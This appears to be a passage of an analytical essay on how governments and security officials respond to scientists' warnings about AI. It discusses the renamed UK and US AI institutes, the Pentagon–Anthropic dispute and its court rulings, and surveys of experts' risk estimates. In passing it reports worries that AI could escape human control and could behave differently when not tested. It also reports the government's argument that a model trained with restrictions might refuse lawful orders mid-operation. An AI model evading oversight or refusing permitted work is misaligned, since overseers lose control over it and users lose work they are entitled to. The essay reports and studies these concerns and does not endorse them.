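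The comparison cannot explain these large differences. The commission's job was to study national security, while the order gave instructions to agencies across the government, so the order would naturally say more about regulation. The commission's text is an interim report from 2019, when Donald Trump was president and ChatGPT did not exist. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the president's politics may matter as well as the institution, but they call the evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's own orders, from 2020, leaned towards the language of risk.

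The choice of texts is another weakness. The article divides only twenty-five texts among three groups and does not list them all. CNN and the *New York Times* represent the whole press, and the technical group includes Project 2025, a political programme by conservative think tanks. Most importantly, the study compares different authors instead of following one warning from scientists to officials. It therefore shows that scientists and officials describe the danger differently, but not that officials changed what scientists told them.

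Security agencies also do not always look for a foreign enemy. In 2025 the head of MI5 warned of AI systems that might one day evade human control. He described a possible future harm and named no hostile state, which is risk-based language in the American study's terms.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer such language because it leaves room for lasting rules and agreements between rivals, though they admit it can also make people feel permanently insecure. Their preference is reasonable, but it rests on earlier scholarship because counting codes cannot show which kind of language leads to better policy.

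### What "safety" means in three jurisdictions

Officials may also adopt a warning in the scientists' own words and mean something else by them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined the company that words such as "safety" keep in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. For each pair of terms they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

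NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the two terms only appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as they would by chance.

Guo and Zhang then drew a network for each jurisdiction, with lines between associated terms. Degree centrality measures how many other terms a term is linked to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang use it to find the procedures or subjects through which a government acts.

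| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest term to "safety" (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

One analysis concludes that the EU governs AI as a product to certify before sale, the United States as an engineered system whose failures each sector must manage, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. It calls this "structural incommensurability". Officials can read one another's documents and agree on principles, but the word "safety" leads to different procedures in each place. If this is right, Chinese and Western scientists could persuade all three governments to act on "AI safety" and get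 product certificates in the EU, reliability tests in the United States and content controls in China, none of which would necessarily address the danger the scientists had in mind.

The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the United States. "Health" occurs 83 times in the European texts, often near "safety". In the American texts, "safety" occurs only 26 times. "Robustness" and "reliability" probably occur once each, because each appears in 15 windows and a single use of a word falls inside 15 successive windows. The claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on one or two sentences. The Chinese link between *anquan* and stability is based on about nine mentions of stability.

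The texts that Guo and Zhang name are also mainly civilian, including the EU's AI Act and the same Biden order that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied. None comes from a defence ministry, so their results provide little evidence of how armed forces understand AI. Guo and Zhang go too far when they argue that governments regulating different things cannot be competing for a single asset. China may regulate chatbots to maintain social order while its army competes with the American army for the same military advantage.

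The line between civilian rules and security policy is in dispute. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) describes an unresolved struggle over whether Europe should regulate AI largely with military uses in mind.

### Two safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each renamed a government AI safety institute in 2025, so each body can be compared before and after the change. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

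The UK AI Safety Institute's remit did change when it was rebranded. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes an official statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military uses of frontier AI.

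The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that every danger on the new list had a human perpetrator. An institute that studied only misuse would miss the ways an AI system might fail by itself. English speakers use "safety" for things that may fail by themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" for protection against attack. Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both, so the change of name would be hard to express in Chinese.

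The objection was fair to the list but too pessimistic about the institute. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grant programme under its new name, which offered up to £200,000 for research that included human oversight and control of highly capable systems. The institute also kept testing for abilities that a model would need to escape control. It therefore continued its research on loss of control after the move to security, but dropped bias. This may be because an AI system that resists its operators can be treated as an attacker, whereas a biased hiring program has no obvious enemy behind it.

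The American change was less straightforward. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". Yet he gave the centre security tasks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

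Lutnick kept several of the dangers that technical experts had warned about but rejected regulation as the remedy. The word "demonstrable" also favours harms already shown over the scenarios behind warnings about loss of control, although his list does not exclude those scenarios. Much else stayed the same. The new body remained within NIST, the federal standards institute that had housed the old one, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

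Companies also cite national security to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the Trump administration that open markets and "technological dynamism" would best serve national security. The paper argues that once policymakers equate security with leadership in AI, the case against meaningful regulation becomes nearly irresistible. Scientists who persuade officials that AI is powerful enough to endanger the country may also give them a reason to build it faster.

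### Great-power rivalry and the atomic bomb

Nathan Sears thought this usually happened to warnings about human survival. The obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his doctoral dissertation on why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. Sears argued that, without a world authority, the outcome depends on the great powers. They may agree on a response if their leaders see a shared danger, but if the leaders see it as a matter of national security, each state puts its own power first and macrosecuritisation fails because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

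According to Sears, which view prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how influential the domestic groups promoting each view are, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He applied these three conditions to AI, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1942–1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control.

In the atomic case, officials listened closely to scientists. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, before anyone had built a bomb. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists formed groups to campaign for international control. In early 1946, an American government committee asked a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to draft a plan. Bernard Baruch, the American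 representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made important changes to the plan and presented it in June. The Soviet Union proposed a rival plan within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

The US government had accepted the scientists' account of the weapon and had even asked them for a remedy, but by the middle of 1946 it had given up any hope it had of international control. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain what followed. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* says that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for such control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time more people recognised the danger, governments had already organised their defences around nuclear weapons and would have found them hard to give up.

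The history fits Sears's theory but does not prove it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, expected different things from an agreement and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. Talks might have failed even if both leaders had thought mainly of humanity. Historians also risk circular reasoning if they infer what leaders feared from the policies those leaders chose.

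AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make agreement harder. Private companies develop most of it, it is harder for other countries to verify what a developer is doing, and there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the great powers' interests were more sharply opposed in 1946 than they are today.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's argument but point out that a selfish measure can protect other people too. A government afraid of biological attack might make its AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would make the whole world safer. If the United States forced companies to guard their most advanced models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. The United States abandoned its biological weapons programme partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries,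 and on their account this national measure was a step towards the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated afterwards.

This reply works for dangers that a government can reduce at home without falling behind a rival, but not when each government sees the other's progress as the threat. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that such competition could make states less cautious and, in the extreme case, lead one to attack another's data centres.

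### Experts who argue from national interest

Some technical experts make the national security argument themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a matter of national security and that the United States must build it first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay as threat-based, with the "free world" as the referent object and China as the main enemy.

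Aschenbrenner also argued that a country one or two years ahead of its rivals could spend some extra months making superintelligence safe, whereas one only a month or two ahead would lose its lead by doing so. This is a serious point, but the plan works only if a government that has been racing is willing to slow down once it is ahead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The Americans kept working on the bomb after Germany, whose own programme never got far, had surrendered, although they were still at war with Japan.

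Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement in 2023, turned to national interest two years later. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the premise that states seek to preserve their relative power because they cannot count on anyone else's help. AI could transform the economic and military foundations of that power. They propose a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which great powers threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to build destabilising superintelligence. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they use national interest to argue for restraint. Successful deterrence would protect everyone, even though each state was acting selfishly. If it broke down, states might carry out the attacks on data centres that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fear.

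In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht disputes the assumption behind both works that security agencies are bound to take a leading role in AI. Writing in March 2025, Leicht saw little sign of this happening. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the US defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb.

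Leicht argues that confident forecasts that security agencies will get involved in AI could help bring this about. If prominent people make such forecasts, other organisations rewrite their proposals in the language of security so as not to be left out, and money and attention follow. Many of the forecasters would benefit. Established AI companies could gain government contracts that newcomers cannot match, and safety advocates could win over Republicans who dislike regulating commercial products. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran Scale AI, which had just won a defence contract.

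*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that such forecasts may persuade people because nobody has experience of a hypothetical system powerful enough to transform civilisation. Most people do have experience of commercial AI as a useful but limited tool, which makes alarming claims about it less convincing. The paper adds that states could make securitisation easier by moving advanced development into secret programmes, where outsiders would have no experience of it.

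Events since March 2025 have weakened Leicht's evidence. By late 2026 the director of national intelligence was leading talks with AI companies on safety controls, and the Pentagon had been in open dispute with Anthropic. But these events do not show whether the forecasters foresaw the change or helped to cause it. AI models also became much better at hacking in those months, which would have drawn in security agencies even without the forecasts. To show that the forecasters helped to cause the change, a historian would need to find officials who changed policy because of the forecasts.

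Leicht's warning about expertise applies whoever caused the change. Once a government controls the most advanced systems, it can tell critics that they don't know what those systems can do. It can also declare the balance of risks and benefits a matter of national security and remove it from public accountability. Researchers who use the language of national security to get officials' attention may later find that officials have a reason to stop listening to them.

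## When security officials accept technical warnings and when they reject them

Officials can also reject a warning outright. They rarely say in public which experts they believe, so a confidential survey is a good first step towards finding out.

### What security practitioners believe

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The team recruited through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and sent 350 invitations in all. Anyone who finished could claim $150. Of the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, nearly half of them in the Defense Department.

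The median respondent put the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent and bunched at both ends, so few respondents held a view close to the median. The web summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* wrongly presents the median as the share of respondents who expected AI to escape control.

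Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also compared how likely respondents thought an AI catastrophe was, meaning more than 10 million deaths before 2050, with how much risk of catastrophe they thought society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. They report that 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Respondents answered in ranges, and the 61 per cent includes 16 per cent who chose the same range for both questions, so they may not have thought the risk exceeded their limit. The other 45 per cent clearly did.

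More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose such work, and probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on a questionnaire about it. The survey team acknowledges this problem. The results therefore describe officials and experts who deal with AI, not the armed forces or intelligence services as a whole. This limitation matters less for studying influence on policy, since they write the threat assessments. Most respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent, so they were not uniformly alarmed.

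The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the survey. In October 2025, the month the project began, a public statement from the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A sponsor with that aim would welcome alarming results. The think tank says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and they published enough about their method for readers to find the weaknesses above. The sponsor's concerns may have affected the choice of questions more than the answers.

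### Why agreement with forecasters does not show deference

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge in every field by 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that such dates are close to those of professional forecasters. The agreement could reflect deference, but it could also exist because both groups had watched the same models improve, or because the survey team had recruited people who already mixed with forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, advised on the questions, and two of its staff co-wrote the report.

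A researcher could test for deference by asking respondents where they got the dates they gave. A better test would be to show an expert forecast to a random half of them and see whether their answers moved towards it. A survey without such a comparison cannot show why officials believe what they do.

The written comments suggest that many respondents depended on AI companies without trusting them much. Several complained that the government could not check what vendors told it, and one called policymakers "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Hansen and Nissenbaum had described the same problem in cyber security, where officials have reason to doubt the experts but nobody else to ask.

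### Coxon's resignation and the Pentagon's reply

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he left two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares. That made it harder for critics to accuse him of advertising his employer's product, as they had accused signatories of the 2023 extinction statement.

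Senior researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. OpenAI announced that Christiano was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. These researchers went further than the employees' letter of July, which had not mentioned extinction.

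Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was unimpressed by Coxon's message. He called it a well-written tweet that had brought everyone's fears together, and told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the danger.

Michael had some grounds for doubting Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate, which no experiment had produced. Inside an AI company, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone. An official could therefore reject the number without rejecting expertise. But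 in his reported remarks Michael offered no estimate of his own, and "doom loop" describes the state of mind of people who worry about AI rather than their evidence.

Other politicians reacted differently. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its initial public offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

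Michael also had a quarrel with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer. He told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company and would soon move the rest.

### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a danger when it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, or when it awarded the company an agreement worth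 up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He said he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in military operations.

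Anthropic is well placed to make the argument about weapons, which is mainly technical. But the argument about surveillance is largely about law and liberty, and an AI company has no special authority on those subjects. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it was not simply giving expert advice.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from military work on security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the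 limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal designation was dated 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

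Hegseth had made a securitising move in which the threat was an American supplier. When Anthropic sued, judges became part of the audience.

### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

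On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The entire official case for the designation was a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic had no technical means of accessing a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Officials had also continued to discuss how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Lin thought these discussions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

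On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI.

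The wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict. The law before Lin concerns what an "adversary" may do to a system, while the one before the appeals court covers "any person". The judges also gave the same events different weight. Lin examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

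The judgments also differ in scope. Lin struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's power to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

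Some security practitioners sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that surveyed practitioners, had joined Panetta in an earlier brief for Anthropic, so it too had taken a side in the dispute.

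### Are AI models too opaque to evaluate?

At a hearing before Lin on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. An engineer can open a radio and check it against the design for parts that should not be there, but nobody can predict everything a language model will do by reading the vast set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. If inspection cannot rule out a hidden flaw, the buyer has to trust the supplier, and the government said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

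This argument begins with the point that AI systems are not fully understood, which AI researchers themselves say and governments acknowledged at Bletchley Park in 2023. Judges in Washington also found the point persuasive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

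But all large models are opaque, including those of the suppliers Hegseth preferred, so only distrust can explain why he singled out Anthropic. The two courts disagreed about whether the reasons for that distrust were lawful. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each Claude model before approving it. They gave it realistic tasks and compared its responses with those of people and other models. Such tests might well miss a hidden flaw, since a model can behave differently when it is not being tested. Lin found nothing in the official record to explain why the tests would be insufficient.

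The argument also supports Amodei's caution. If the Pentagon cannot tell how a model will behave, it has a good reason not to let the model choose targets without human supervision. When a government stresses how little anyone understands these systems, a warning that they are unreliable becomes harder to dismiss.

The government's best reply is that a refusal can be as dangerous as a mistake. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Commanders already use imperfect equipment and can decide not to rely on it for a particular task, but they have more trouble planning around a model that may decline an order for reasons its maker chose. This worry is reasonable for the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. It applies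 less well to the two limits in dispute, which were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

If suppliers could choose which lawful operations their products may support, a company's policy would take precedence over the decisions of an elected government. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei, and a new chief executive could change the company's policy. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department.

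Anthropic did not dispute that the government makes military decisions. It refused to supply its product for two purposes and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason to say so and refuse to sell it for that use, whatever the customer's authority.

Congress is also part of the elected government. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list three bills, introduced within a few months of the dispute, that would write limits like Anthropic's into law. In their survey of people who work on security and AI, narrow majorities supported Anthropic's two limits, with 56 per cent in favour of a ban on lethal autonomous action without human authorisation and 52 per cent in favour of a ban on AI in mass surveillance.

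The democratic argument is right about who should have the final say. It strongly supports the Pentagon's finding another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It gives much weaker support to an order that stops a contractor from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. It also cannot establish whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, because overruling the engineers, even if Hegseth is entitled to do so, would not reduce the model's mistakes.

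### Do officials defer only when it suits them?

Hegseth's meeting with Amodei suggests a pattern of selective deference, in which security officials accept what experts tell them about AI's capabilities but reject their advice to hold back. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 fits this pattern. It accepts that developers cannot yet make AI behave entirely as intended, but calls for going faster because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

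Michael's statements also fit this pattern. In March he warned that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In September he dismissed researchers who feared losing control of AI. Sabotage by a company is a different risk from an AI system escaping human oversight, but he took the technology's unpredictability more seriously when it counted against one supplier than when it was a reason to slow the whole industry.

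Security officials do accept some restraint. In 2025 the head of MI5 warned about AI evading human control. American policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and 96 per cent of respondents to the practitioner survey wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials may accept restraint more easily when they already believed in it, as with nuclear weapons, or when a warning commits them only to further study, as with MI5.

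Accepting experts' claims about capabilities may also involve little deference. A general can watch Claude summarise intelligence reports and judge the result, but he cannot observe a catastrophe that has not happened. Officials who believe only what they can see for themselves may be applying the same standard of evidence to capability claims and to warnings. This explains much of the reaction to Coxon but less of the Anthropic dispute, because the Pentagon could have tested Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. In Lin's account of the February meeting, Hegseth answered the company by pointing to other suppliers, not to test results.

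Institutional mission may also explain why the Pentagon and Britain's AI Security Institute reacted to AI so differently. Armed forces exist to win wars, so they see limits on a useful weapon as a handicap, whereas testers at a safety institute are employed to find faults. But mission does not explain the timing, because the Pentagon had the same mission in July 2025, when it signed an agreement with Anthropic while both limits were in force. Between then and the designation, it planned to deploy Claude more widely, and Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. A change in policy at the top fits these dates better than a permanent military outlook.

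Party politics played some part. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of it. But the same administration had awarded the company its $200 million agreement, and Cruz's alarm in September shows that not all Republicans dismissed warnings about AI.

General distrust of companies cannot be the main reason either. Many survey respondents distrusted the industry, but the Pentagon turned to OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic, and Michael was counting on industry cooperation to contain the dangers of AI. He and Hegseth specifically distrusted Anthropic, which had refused them something and criticised them in public.

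Selective deference describes the Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 fairly well, but the evidence comes from one department's dispute with one supplier under one secretary. A better test would involve advice from experts with whom officials had no quarrel. In June 2026 Trump directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and bring in frontier models faster. The department's own testers might then report that a model is not reliable enough to select targets. If officials followed that advice, their distrust of Anthropic would better explain what happened in February. If they overruled it without contrary evidence, the case for selective deference would be much stronger.

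## How non-experts can judge which AI experts to trust

An official who doesn't want to defer to whichever expert is most convenient still has to choose between experts who contradict each other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1 per cent. An official who averaged the two estimates would get a figure that neither man believes.

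In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between rival experts while remaining a novice. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing her claims with what they know themselves, but a novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to do this. Goldman was less pessimistic than the philosopher John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind. He thought a novice could consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how others appraise their competence, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

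He also distinguished a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and who believes what, but may be wrong about those questions. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but nobody can yet tell who is an expert in the strong sense, because the main question is still open.

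### Judging an argument without being able to check it

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, by checking its premises and whether they support the conclusion, because the important premises are usually technical. Goldman suggests that she can still watch how two experts handle each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other keeps leaving them unanswered, she has some reason to think the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too.

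Field asked 111 AI researchers and engineers whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, and 35 per cent agreed that they can. A common objection is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. A minister may be unable to judge this idea, but she can ask an expert who agrees with the claim to answer it. If he replies that language models have no goals of their own, she can ask an expert who raises the objection for evidence that they do. She can follow the argument some way before it becomes too technical for her.

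Many AI researchers are themselves unfamiliar with this argument. Of Field's respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who were more familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

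Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. In an experiment within the survey, respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test and only 87 people got far enough in the survey to be counted.

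### How divided AI researchers are

A minister might instead ask what most experts think. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. An official could therefore truthfully cite the same survey for a risk of one in twenty or about one in six.

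O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to such questions in *What are AI researchers worried about?* because the questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. The team, based at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in Britain. When asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 10 per cent for misuse. In a separate question, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

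These answers show that extinction does not dominate AI researchers' thinking, but not that researchers consider it impossible or even very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. Karanam, who read and sorted the answers, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a group larger than the 3 per cent was worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values.

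Field's much smaller survey shows how easily the wording can mislead. In it, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These total 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A campaigner on either side could quote one figure and omit the other.

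*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the most alarming results. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. The estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17 per cent to 9 per cent.

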